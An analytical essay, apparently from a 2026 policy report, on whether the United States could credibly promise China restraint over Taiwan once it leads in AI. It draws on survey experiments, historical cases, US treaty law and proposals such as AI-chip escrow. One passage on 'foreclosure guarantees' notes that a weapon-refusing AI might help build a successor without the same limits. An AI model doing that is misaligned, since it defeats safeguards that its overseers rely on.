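Shared benefits from AI could serve as the compensation that Sechser recommends. Pauly doubts that compensation solves the problem, because the weaker side may still suspect that it will be punished anyway. This objection seems right for AI models that China would only rent, but less so for benefits it could keep.

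Low success rates do not prove that weaker states disbelieve the promises. The rates could also be low because powerful states ask for more and so run a greater risk of refusal, as Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. If Sechser is right, Washington would do better to ask Beijing only for restraint over Taiwan than to demand that it also halt its most advanced AI projects.

### What survey experiments have found

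*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, tested some of these ideas in a March 2018 survey experiment on 1,028 Americans. Respondents imagined that in 2025 China demanded American recognition of its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China's leader promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused. Americans were therefore judging a Chinese promise, whereas in a Taiwan settlement Beijing would be judging an American one.

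The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region. They also told some respondents that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, and told others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

Chinese superiority reduced belief in China's promise by 0.18 points on a five-point scale but increased belief in its threat by 0.40 points, and overall made respondents more willing to give in. A record of keeping the agreement with Vietnam increased belief in the promise by 0.34 points without noticeably weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

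Greater power weakened the promise but still helped the stronger side get its way, which could reassure advocates of a US lead. However, the typical respondent initially thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more credible. Cebul and colleagues warn that when a threat is already highly credible, more power may add little to its credibility while continuing to weaken the promise. Threats by a dominant United States would probably already be that credible.

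The balance of power also had only a small effect on how far respondents believed the promise, explaining by itself less than 1% of the variation. The respondents were members of the public answering questions about uninhabited islands, whereas Xi would be deciding about Taiwan. When China pressed Vietnam for more in the experiment, it was both breaking its word and behaving aggressively, so the results don't show which of these made people distrust it.

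Another survey experiment, in May 2024, separated the effect of a broken commitment from that of the military build-up that broke it. All 1,515 American respondents read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, and some also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. For China, that information reduced belief in future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of respondents who thought China likely to keep its commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by 0.16 points and the share by five percentage points, though the fall in the share was not statistically significant.

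Breaking a promise therefore seems to damage a country's credibility, and a rival's more than an ally's. But when the researchers asked about trust or willingness to work with each government, they found no evidence that China suffered more than Japan. If people in China react as Americans did, breaking a promise on Taiwan would damage Washington's credibility with Beijing, though a United States that expected to dominate might not care.

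A president who broke such a promise might also lose support at home. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, but a later attempt to replicate the result failed. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, an experiment with 1,404 Americans, found that people expect foreign leaders to suffer at home for backing down from a threat, in dictatorships as well as democracies, but it did not test promises of restraint. Beijing would have little reason to expect American voters to punish a president for being too generous to Taiwan.

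### Can a dominant state bind itself?

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry gives a more hopeful account of dominance in *After Victory* (2001). A state that has just won a major war can use its power to take as much as possible, or it can accept limits on that power by building institutions that give weaker states a say. If it accepts limits, it gives up some immediate gains, but weaker states have less reason to resist it or ally against it, and the rules may continue to serve its interests after its power has declined.

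Ikenberry's main example is American policy after 1945. Washington joined its allies in NATO and in economic institutions such as the International Monetary Fund, through which Western European governments could influence American decisions. The openness of American politics also let them anticipate many of those decisions. Ikenberry's reasoning would favour offering China a generous settlement while the United States was strong. It explains why a dominant state might choose to take less than it could, which would make peace possible in the worked example.

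His argument applies much less clearly to a rival. America's allies after 1945 shared an enemy, and many feared that American troops would leave, whereas China would like fewer American forces near its coast. Washington also wanted its allies to recover their strength, but advocates of a US lead want China to stay behind. NATO reassured West Germany's neighbours partly by organising them against the Soviet Union.

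Ikenberry argues that Western institutions made it easier for Soviet leaders, who were outside them, to accept German unification in 1990, because NATO and the European Community would restrain a larger Germany. China already belongs to many of the institutions the United States helped to build, including the World Trade Organization (WTO). But Washington blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until it stopped working in December 2019, so Chinese officials know that a powerful member can loosen its own restraints.

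### The assurances on NATO in 1990

The four cases below show some of the ways a strong state's promise can fail or last. They are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often strong states keep their word. They are well known because people still argue about them, while promises that strong states quietly keep attract much less attention.

In February 1990 the Soviet Union had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany, and its rights as a victor in the Second World War gave it a say over German unification. On 9 February the US secretary of state, James Baker, asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO or one inside NATO with an assurance that the alliance's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. Gorbachev said any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed.

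American officials dropped this formula within weeks. The September treaty on Germany barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany after Soviet forces left, but placed no limit on NATO membership for countries farther east.

The balance of power then changed enormously. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, dissolved in July 1991, and the Soviet Union collapsed that December. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. Seven more countries followed in 2004, including three former Soviet republics.

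Historians dispute whether NATO's enlargement into eastern Europe broke a promise. Mark Kramer argues that the talks in 1990 concerned Germany and produced no pledge about the rest of eastern Europe. Joshua Shifrinson argues that American officials repeatedly gave Soviet leaders informal assurances against expansion, and that such assurances matter in diplomacy even without a treaty. Gorbachev supported parts of both arguments in 2014, when he said that NATO's enlargement had not been discussed in 1990 but violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

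The written promise has fared much better. Western governments have broadly respected the limits on forces in the former East Germany, although Moscow protested in 2024 when Germany opened a multinational naval headquarters in Rostock. As with the 1982 communiqué on arms sales, much depended on what the parties put in the public text.

Even a written ban on enlargement might not have lasted. The Soviet Union, which had received Baker's assurance, no longer existed, and Poland and its neighbours wanted to join NATO. Taiwan's voters could similarly come to want something that Washington had promised Beijing it would prevent.

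### Libya's disarmament and the intervention of 2011

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, responded to greater American threats by seeking more protection. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 he offered Washington help against terrorism, but he also paid a Pakistani-led smuggling network between $100 million and $200 million for a plant to enrich uranium. When secret talks with the United States and Britain began in March 2003, he feared they were a trap.

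Pauly describes how the two governments slowly persuaded him otherwise. In October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying parts for the plant, but told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. Qaddafi's son later said that this discretion had convinced his father of their good faith. The two governments also kept Israel and hostile officials in Washington out of the talks. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December, Qaddafi hesitated again. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, reassured him in a half-hour phone call, and two days later Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

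Libya received much of what it had been promised. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Britain and Libya pledged in a letter that year not to use force against each other. Washington gave no formal security guarantee.

In 2011 an uprising began in Libya, and Qaddafi threatened to crush it. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and a NATO air campaign that included the United States and Britain helped the rebels overthrow him. The rebels killed him that October.

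Pauly regards this as a broken promise but finds hardly any debate about it in the memoirs of President Barack Obama and his advisers. A few junior officials warned that countries such as Iran might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on to protecting civilians and supporting democracy. William Burns, a senior diplomat who had negotiated with Libya, credited Qaddafi with keeping his side of the bargain. Obama and his advisers barely considered the bargain in making their decision, whereas in the theory of commitment problems a strong state breaks its word because it sees an advantage in doing so.

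Washington could overlook a promise on Taiwan in the same way if, for example, Chinese police were shooting protesters in Hong Kong and Congress wanted to respond by supporting Taipei. But the Libyan case does not show that Qaddafi fell because he gave up his weapons programme. He had no working bomb in 2003, and the revolt began at home. American officials could also argue that the deal covered his weapons and did not protect him from the consequences of attacking his own people. China, unlike Libya, would keep its nuclear arsenal under any of the proposals discussed so far.

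### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement with Iran was more detailed and had more parties. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and intrusive inspections, and in return the United States, European governments and the United Nations lifted sanctions. Pauly attributes the agreement partly to careful assurance. The Obama administration separated the nuclear dispute from its complaints about missiles and terrorism, and discouraged Israel from attacking. Gary Samore, an Obama adviser, recalled that at one point a different American official visited Israel every week, because an Israeli strike during a visit would have been too embarrassing.

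President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, after his own administration had repeatedly certified that Iran was complying. He restored the sanctions and presented Iran with 12 demands that went far beyond the deal. American voters had elected a president who disliked the deal, but there had been no great shift in power since 2015.

Iran conceded less than it had before, even though the pressure hurt it more. It negotiated the original agreement after its oil exports had fallen to just over one million barrels a day. In 2020 they fell below half a million, yet Iran expanded its nuclear programme and eventually enriched uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. This is some of the best evidence that pressure works badly without a believable promise to remove it. However, Washington was also asking for much more, which could explain Iran's refusal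 equally well.

When President Joe Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021, Tehran wanted a guarantee that no later president would abandon it. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". In a smaller bargain in 2023, Iran released five American prisoners, and Washington allowed $6 billion of Iranian money to move to Qatar. Before Iran could spend any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States had the money frozen again. Beijing could likewise lose promised access to AI over a dispute unrelated to Taiwan.

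By 2025 Iran was weaker. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah, and the friendly government in Syria had fallen. The United States and Iran were negotiating again when Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before their next scheduled meeting. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In September UN sanctions returned under a procedure written into the 2015 agreement.

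Washington had left the 2015 agreement seven years before the strikes, and Iran had long since exceeded the agreement's limits, so the strikes did not directly break the promise. They still fit the fear that a stronger state will use force once its opponent becomes more vulnerable. Attacking China would be far more dangerous than attacking Iran, so Iran's experience is better evidence of how long American sanctions relief lasts than of the risk of an American attack on China.

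Iran's case also suggests that fear can sometimes work without much assurance. Iran scaled back its secret weapons work in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, although Washington had offered it almost no reassurance. Pauly concedes that the theory fails this test. But Iran's concession was partial, since it continued some research in secret and kept the option of building a bomb.

### The promise not to invade Cuba

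In October 1962 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and much stronger conventional forces around Cuba. President John Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba under UN supervision, the United States would give assurances against an invasion. He also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev removed his missiles, and the United States had removed its missiles from Turkey by April 1963.

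Kennedy's 1962 promise not to invade Cuba was legally weak. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so one of Kennedy's conditions was never met, and Kennedy stated the assurance in qualified terms that November. Even so, the Nixon administration confirmed the understanding with Moscow in 1970, and the United States did not invade Cuba during the rest of the Cold War or in the three decades after the Soviet collapse, when Moscow could have done little about it.

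The promise not to invade Cuba therefore survived changes of president and a large shift in power towards the United States. But it covered only invasion, and the CIA went on supporting sabotage and plotting to kill Castro. An invasion would have been an unmistakable breach, whereas Washington and Beijing could keep arguing about whether a new radar or a presidential visit amounted to support for Taiwan's independence.

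Cuba may have been safe for reasons other than Kennedy's promise not to invade. An invasion would have been bloody, and until 1991 the Soviet Union could have retaliated elsewhere, perhaps in Berlin. After the Soviet collapse, Cuba posed little threat to the United States, which had less to gain by invading. A promise to Beijing would likewise be safest if Washington had little to gain by breaking it, but a strong interest in Taiwan's chip factories could give it a reason to.

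### What Beijing says about these promises

Chinese officials have used several of these cases to criticise the United States as unreliable. In February 2022 Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused Washington of expanding NATO towards Russia in breach of its assurances. The next month a vice foreign minister, Le Yucheng, warned that American strategy in Asia was as dangerous as NATO's enlargement. After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, said the United States had damaged its credibility as a party to any international negotiation.

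Beijing's main complaint about Libya was that NATO had gone beyond its UN mandate to protect civilians. China had abstained when the Security Council authorised force in March 2011. That October, it joined Russia in vetoing a resolution on Syria.

These statements also serve China's interests, since they defend its partners and discourage other countries from relying on Washington. But some Chinese scholars see reliability itself as a source of power. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University argues that a leading state needs "strategic credibility" to keep its followers, and that Trump weakened America's credibility by withdrawing from international agreements.

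In October 1950 American forces fighting in Korea crossed the 38th parallel into the North, and Washington promised that it had no designs on China. The historian Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues cite, argues that Mao dismissed the promise because the advance had convinced him that war with the United States was inevitable. Chinese troops entered the war that month.

China's behaviour suggests it still prefers to rely on its own forces. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. Beijing has several reasons for the expansion, but a larger arsenal would protect it whether or not Washington kept its word.

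## Can a US president bind Congress, later presidents and Taipei?

The F-16 sale, the withdrawal from the Iran deal and the intervention in Libya all happened under a later president than the one who had made the promise, so Beijing would want to know how much of a deal on Taiwan the next president could undo. That depends on the deal's legal form, and the forms that are hardest to undo need votes in Congress, where Taiwan has many supporters. Taiwan would have no vote on a deal in any form, but it could make one very hard to carry out.

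### Five legal forms

The US Constitution describes only one way to make an international agreement, a treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate. But presidents make most commitments in other ways, as Mulligan explains in *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a guide for Congress.

| Form | Who must approve it | Who can end it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken statement | The president | Any later president | In a sentence |
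| Communiqué | The president | Any later president | In a day |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Any later president | In a day, or after an agreed notice period |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two thirds of both houses over a veto | Congress, by passing another statute | Usually months or years |
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the Senate | In practice, any later president | After a notice period, often six months or a year |

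A spoken statement or an ordinary communiqué is only a political commitment, so a president can drop it without breaking the law. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was such a commitment, so Trump could leave it without a vote. An executive agreement binds the United States under international law, but if a president can make it without Congress, that president or a successor can end it the same way.

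Congress sometimes approves an executive agreement by ordinary majorities, as it does with trade deals. The Justice Department concluded in 2018 that a president could leave even an agreement approved this way unless Congress had restricted withdrawal, though no court has tested the claim. But The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out that leaving an agreement does not repeal the statute that puts it into effect. If Congress had written a cap on arms sales into law, a president who abandoned the deal with Beijing would still have to obey the cap, unless Congress had made it conditional on the deal.

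A treaty would also let Beijing read any conditions the Senate attached before committing itself, though it might dislike them. The president must accept these conditions in order to ratify the treaty, and they often require the United States to interpret the text as the president and senators understood it when they approved it. In 1982, by contrast, Reagan put his most demanding condition on arms sales to Taiwan in a private memorandum.

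### How the defence treaty with Taiwan ended

Washington's 1954 treaty with Taipei allowed either side to end it on one year's notice. Carter gave notice in December 1978 without asking the Senate. Republican senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him, and in October 1979 a federal judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a majority in each house. An appeals court reversed that ruling. On 13 December, 18 days before the treaty was due to end, the Supreme Court, without hearing oral argument, ordered the lower court to dismiss the case.

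The justices could not agree on why, as their opinions in *Goldwater v. Carter* show (Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013). Four thought the dispute was a political question for Congress and the president to settle. Lewis Powell thought a court could decide it, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president, which it had not done. William Brennan would have upheld Carter's action because presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise. Two others wanted the Court to hear full arguments. The treaty ended without the Court ruling on whether Carter had the power to end it.

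Later presidents have relied on the same power. When George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, 32 members of Congress sued, and lost for similar reasons. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that Congress could not even require a president to give it 120 days' notice before leaving a treaty.

Some scholars disagree. *Leaving the Twilight Zone*, a law review article, argues that Congress can stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty alone, partly because the framers wanted the new republic to be a reliable diplomatic partner. Congress tried to do this in December 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. A similar law for a treaty with China would give the courts the clear conflict between Congress and the president that Powell found missing in 1979, but nobody can be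 sure how they would rule.

Beijing welcomed Carter's decision because the treaty protected Taiwan. A later president could use the same power to end a treaty that protected Beijing.

### What Congress could do to a deal

Congress responded to Carter with the Taiwan Relations Act, passing the final version by 339 to 50 in the House and 85 to 4 in the Senate. The act requires the president and Congress to base decisions about which weapons Taiwan gets "solely" on their judgment of its needs. A president who capped sales in exchange for Chinese concessions would struggle to argue that the cap was based only on Taiwan's needs.

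The act has not forced Trump to send Congress the formal notification for the stalled $14 billion arms package, though. Congress can approve a sale and object to a delay, but it has not found a way to make a president send the notification. In May, eight senators from both parties wrote to Trump that support for Taiwan "is not up for negotiation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Four senators then proposed a resolution backing arms sales (Chalfant, *Senators pitch bipartisan affirmation of US-Taiwan ties amid arms sale pause*, 2026). In June, a US diplomat, Michael DeSombre, said that Trump supported the Six Assurances but gave no date for the sale (Sim, *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*, 2026). By October, 21 Democratic senators were asking Trump to speed up the delivery of aid already approved (webindia123, *US senators urge Trump to expedite defence deliveries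 to Taiwan*, 2026).

The most relevant pending bill is the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act, which senators introduced in November 2025. The bill would require a president to notify Congress before changing arms sales or longstanding policy, or before pressing Taiwan to negotiate. Congress would then have up to 60 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the action, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet Joins Legislation to Codify Six Assurances for Taiwan* (2026). A House committee has approved an identical bill, Taipei Times (2025) reported. The Senate version was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's tracker, *Six Assurances to Taiwan Act*.

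A president with the support of 34 senators could still change policy under the bill, although Bennet's office describes it as preventing any unilateral change. The president could veto a joint resolution, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override the veto. A treaty also needs two thirds of the Senate, so a president with the support of between 34 and 66 senators could carry out an informal deal with Beijing but could not turn it into a treaty.

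Parts of the bill might also fail in court. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a law about how passports described Jerusalem, because only the president can recognise foreign states and their territory. A president might make the same argument against a law that fixed the American position on Taiwan's sovereignty.

Other bills would penalize Chinese aggression or investigate delays in arms deliveries, but would not order the president to deliver anything. The PROTECT Taiwan Act, which is meant to shut China out of international financial bodies if it threatens the island, passed the House in February 2026 and went to a Senate committee, according to The Lobby News' *PROTECT Taiwan Act*. The First Island Chain Deterrence Act would have Congress's auditors investigate why American weapons reach Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines so late, according to FAPA (2026), a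 Taiwanese-American advocacy group. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

Defence bills have a better chance because Congress passes one every year. In June the House Armed Services Committee voted 44 to 12 to approve up to $1 billion for Taiwan's defence (Taipei Times, *US House approves Taiwan defense bill*, 2026). The Senate version would let the Pentagon set up a war reserve stockpile for the island (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Senate panel approves defense bill with Taiwan war stockpile provision*, 2026). This could undercut a limit on arms sales, because Washington would be storing weapons instead of selling them. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization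 Act*, 2026).

These bills authorise programmes, but the money comes from separate spending bills. The House passed one in July with $500 million for Taiwan to buy American weapons, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. House passes bill with US$500 million in military financing for Taiwan* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) shows that the Senate's defence spending bill was still a committee draft on 15 November.

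### Why a hard promise to make is also hard to break

Support for Taiwan in Congress makes it harder for a president to offer Beijing a credible concession. Trump could tell Xi in private that he would cap arms sales, but Xi would know that Congress might fund a stockpile the following month. A president could also use Congress to bargain, by telling Beijing that senators would never accept a larger concession. Beijing might believe this, since the senators' letters are public.

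The same resistance would protect a concession that got through Congress. If Congress passed a cap on arms sales, a president who wanted to lift it would have to persuade both houses to change the law. Such a law can last for decades. The Taiwan Relations Act has survived for 47 years under eight presidents, several of whom wanted closer relations with Beijing, though its durability has mostly helped Taipei so far.

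If Beijing thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Washington will abandon a deal in each new presidential term, the deal has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving four terms. If breaking the deal also required Congress, and the risk fell to one in twenty per term, that chance would be about 81%. In the earlier example, where Washington promised Beijing 0.3 of the future, Beijing had to be 61% confident that Washington would keep its word. The comparison is rough, because a deal that broke down after 12 years would still have given Beijing something, but it suggests that a deal's legal form could decide whether it is worth accepting.

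Beijing may still prefer a presidential statement, although it is weaker than a treaty. It can get a statement this year, while a treaty could take years and fail in public.

### What Taipei could do

A deal made without consulting Taipei could still fail there. Taiwan's easiest response would be to appeal to Congress, where both of Taiwan's main parties have contacts. In June 2026, members of the House welcomed Han Kuo-yu, the KMT politician who presides over Taiwan's legislature, according to ABC News' *US Congress welcomes Taiwan's parliamentary leader to Washington* (2026).

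Taiwan would find it difficult to buy weapons elsewhere. France sold it frigates and 60 Mirage fighters in the early 1990s, but Beijing retaliated by closing the French consulate in Guangzhou, and in January 1994 France promised not to allow new arms sales to the island. Few governments have wanted to risk similar retaliation since.

Taiwan can build more of its own weapons. Focus Taiwan reported in September 2026 that Taiwan had received the last two of its locally built Brave Eagle training jets and was testing its first home-built submarine, the Hai Kun. But the jets have American-designed engines and the submarine has an American combat system, so Washington could hold up such projects by refusing export licences. Drones and anti-ship missiles would be easier to make without American help. Taiwan also worked secretly on nuclear weapons until 1988, when a senior scientist defected and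 Washington forced it to stop. Restarting that work would risk provoking a Chinese attack.

Taipei's chip industry gives it better leverage. The economics ministry has approved $44 billion of TSMC investment in the United States since 2020, according to a headline in Focus Taiwan, and the ministry could refuse to approve more. A refusal would quickly affect American AI companies. But Taiwan would be hurting its most important customers when it needed their government's protection.

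Changing the constitution to declare independence is much less likely. At least three quarters of all legislators must attend the vote, three quarters of those present must approve the amendment, and more than half of all eligible voters must then support it in a referendum. The KMT has nearly half the seats and could block any such amendment. Even a proposal to lower the voting age to 18, which all the main parties supported, failed in 2022 with about 5.6 million votes in favour when it needed 9.6 million. Beijing therefore has less reason to fear a sudden legal declaration than its warnings suggest. It would have more reason to worry about gradual steps, such as new official contacts abroad, which a Taiwanese president can take without amending the constitution.

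The parties would probably respond differently. The DPP would reject any text that treated Taiwan's status as a matter for Washington and Beijing. The KMT opposes independence, so it might accept an American statement that does the same, and it could present the deal as a reason to talk to Beijing. It would find a limit on arms sales harder to welcome, because much of the special defence budget it helped pass in May is for American weapons.

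Few voters want immediate independence or unification. In National Chengchi University's long-running surveys, about six in ten people in recent years have wanted to keep the status quo indefinitely or decide later. About a quarter have leaned towards independence and fewer than one in ten towards unification. A guarantee of the status quo would therefore give most people roughly what they want, at least for now, but they might resent how it came about.

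### Japan's stake

Japan's westernmost inhabited island is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, and American forces would probably need bases in Japan to defend it. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. Beijing responded with economic and diplomatic pressure. In March 2026 a US House committee voted 45 to 0 to approve a resolution condemning that pressure, according to the bill tracker LegiList.

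The Japanese government remembers that Nixon gave Japan almost no warning before he announced in July 1971 that he would visit China. If Washington surprised Japan again with a deal on Taiwan, Japan might build up its forces faster, and Beijing would then lose part of what it had gained from the deal.

### Settling Taiwan's future without Taiwan

The Mainland Affairs Council's polls found that most people in Taiwan think the island's future is theirs to decide. Critics of a bargain would probably compare it to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia without including the Czechoslovak government in the negotiations. People in Taiwan would bear the consequences if a bargain failed, and unlike Americans they could not vote out the US president who made it.

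Beijing rejects this argument because it regards Taiwan's people as part of a Chinese nation whose other 1.4 billion members also have a claim. But citizens of the People's Republic cannot vote on Taiwan policy either, and it is hard to see why their government's claim should outweigh the wishes of the island's residents.

A better reply from defenders of limited assurances is that Washington would be making promises only about its own conduct, and Taiwan would keep its elections, courts and army. Every government decides what to say about other countries and which weapons to sell them, so the United States does not need Taiwan's consent to say that it does not support independence. They add that a promise that prevented a war would benefit people in Taiwan more than anyone else.

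The reply is convincing for some terms but not for others. A promise not to use an AI lead to make Taiwan independent would leave the island about as free as it is now. A limit on arms sales would not change Taiwan's institutions but could make them much harder to defend, especially if American forces did not intervene. Endorsing unification would go further and push Taiwan towards an outcome most of its voters reject.

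Even a promise to preserve the status quo is morally problematic if it lasts 30 years. If a later generation of Taiwanese voters no longer feared an invasion and came to want independence, Washington would already have promised to discourage that choice.

Asking for Taiwan's consent would also be complicated. Lai speaks for Taiwan abroad, but his opponents control the legislature, and a referendum on a deal with Beijing could itself cause a crisis. Washington could still consult both Lai's party and the opposition before it offered anything. If neither would accept a term, that would be good evidence that the term affected Taiwan's right to govern itself and not only American conduct.

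## What could make US promises on Taiwan more credible?

A law would slow down a president who wanted to break a promise to Beijing, but it would not change how much the United States could gain by breaking it. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest, who work at research organisations that study AI policy, look for ways to reduce that gain or remove the option of breaking the promise.

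Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean destroying a rival's independence. They fear that other governments might start a preventive war if they expected AI to let the United States do this to them. Their paper does not propose terms for Taiwan, so applying its ideas to the island goes beyond what they argue.

Under the extension, a smaller penalty might be enough to deter Washington, because it would gain much less by breaking a promise about Taiwan than by subjugating China. But a breach over Taiwan could be as hard to define as independence, whereas everyone would recognise an attack on the Chinese state.

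### Two obstacles to a believable promise

The gains from cheating grow with power, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Suppose Washington agreed to forfeit $100 billion, about 0.3% of annual US output, if it broke its word. After 20 years of 15% annual growth, the economy would be 16 times larger and the penalty would be about 0.02% of annual output. American good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how the United States would act once dominant, because other countries can still punish it now.

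The "type shift" problem is that a government's aims may change once it is powerful. New officials may replace the ones who made the promise, or the same officials may want more when they can get it. Patell and Guest express this as a limit on the risk a rival will accept. The rival refrains from preventive war only if p ≤ c/V, where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c is the rival's loss from a preventive war, and V is its loss if the other side exploits its dominance. If exploitation would be four times as bad for the rival as war, the rival will accept a risk of up to 25%.

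The 61% threshold in the earlier example follows the same logic, since it allowed a 39% risk of a broken promise. The formula also shows why Taiwan may be an easier case than survival. If Beijing thought a war would be worse than losing Taiwan, it would have no reason to attack early, even if it didn't trust Washington at all.

### Which signals would an aggressive state copy?

Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's scheme to sort costly signals into four kinds. The applications to Taiwan in the table extend their work.

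| Signal | When Washington pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Possible use on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Yes | A president publicly promises not to support independence and would lose face by doing so |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | The United States gives China $50 billion of medical equipment |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | The United States pays the yearly bill for a joint monitoring centre |
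| Reducible cost | At once, but it gets the money back by keeping its promise | Yes | The United States places AI chips abroad and forfeits them on a breach |

An aggressive government would also be willing to bear the sunk and installment costs. Suppose it could gain 10 from dominating its rival, while a restrained government would gain nothing, and either would lose 3 in a preventive war. The restrained government would give up to 3 to avoid that war. The aggressive one would give up to 13, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance of gaining 10. An aggressive United States would therefore make any gift that a restrained one would, so Beijing would learn nothing about American aims from receiving it. Medical equipment that China could keep might still help compensate it for accepting the status quo.

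A penalty that applies only if the US breaks its promise can lead even an aggressive government to keep it. If such a government would gain 10 by breaking the promise but forfeit 11, it would lose 1 overall. Beijing still could not tell which kind of government it faced, but either kind would keep the promise. In the paper's model, this works whenever the penalty is at least as large as the gain from cheating.

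Public promises probably would not be credible enough. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign governments might want to punish Washington but would no longer have the means. Washington would still have some reason to keep its word, since a country already growing faster than its rivals might prefer being admired to ruling them by force. Patell and Guest think this reason is too weak to rely on. They find reducible costs more promising because Washington would lose something material.

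### Removing the option to attack

A stronger approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action taken now that makes a later attack very difficult or impossible. For example, the United States might build AI systems that could not design certain weapons, or that refused to do so even when the government asked. If Beijing were certain the guarantee worked, it would not have to guess what a future president would want.

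Such certainty would be hard to get. Chinese inspectors would have to confirm that every American system they knew about was safe, and that there were no powerful systems they did not know about. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make a scientific discovery that people could use to make them. It might also help build a successor without the same limits.

A complete guarantee, in which the United States made itself unable to fight near China, would be a mistake because it would reassure Beijing by leaving Taiwan undefended. Any device borrowed from the paper therefore has to limit what Washington can do to China or to Taiwan's status while leaving US forces able to sink an invasion fleet.

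### AI chips held in a third country

When money is put in escrow, a third party holds it until both sides have done what they agreed. But the deposit has to be returned eventually, and an aggressive government could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. The United States would keep the chips in another country and run them remotely, so they could stay there indefinitely and still be useful. If Washington broke its promise, the host country would seize or destroy them.

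In a Taiwan settlement, Washington might forfeit the chips if it recognised the island as an independent state or put a permanent garrison there in peacetime. A neutral host such as Switzerland could easily count the chips, but it would need a panel of judges acceptable to both governments to decide whether a breach had occurred.

The size of the deposit is a harder question. A million chips at $30,000 each would be worth $30 billion, or about 0.1% of a year's American output. In the worked example, breaking the promise gave Washington an extra 0.2 of the total future stakes over Taiwan, so the chips would have to be worth more to Washington than that. They would also age, so Washington would have to keep replacing them. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy or consist of things AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

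A dominant United States might take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of trouble, so Washington would have to act against the host and its rival at the same time. But Washington could also break a promise on Taiwan without seizing the chips, by first moving its important computing home over several years until the chips abroad no longer mattered much.

Whether the deposit would stop Washington from defending Taiwan depends on how the agreement defined a breach. If any American military action near the island counted, China could invade and Washington would forfeit the deposit by responding. The agreement would have to release the chips if China attacked or blockaded Taiwan first, and the judges might then have to decide whether Chinese coast guard "inspections" of merchant ships amounted to a blockade.

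### Weapons that work only in certain places

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent their use for attack. The most ambitious version would fire only after detecting an enemy attack. Patell and Guest think a limit on location would be easier to build and agree on, because the weapon would only have to detect its own position. Their example is a Minuteman III nuclear missile that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The locks that already prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, though they restrain individual officers and not the state that owns the weapons.

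This idea suits Taiwan's geography. American drones and anti-ship missiles could work over the Taiwan Strait but shut down over the Chinese mainland. They could still sink an invasion fleet, but the United States could not use them against the ports and missile launchers supporting the fleet.

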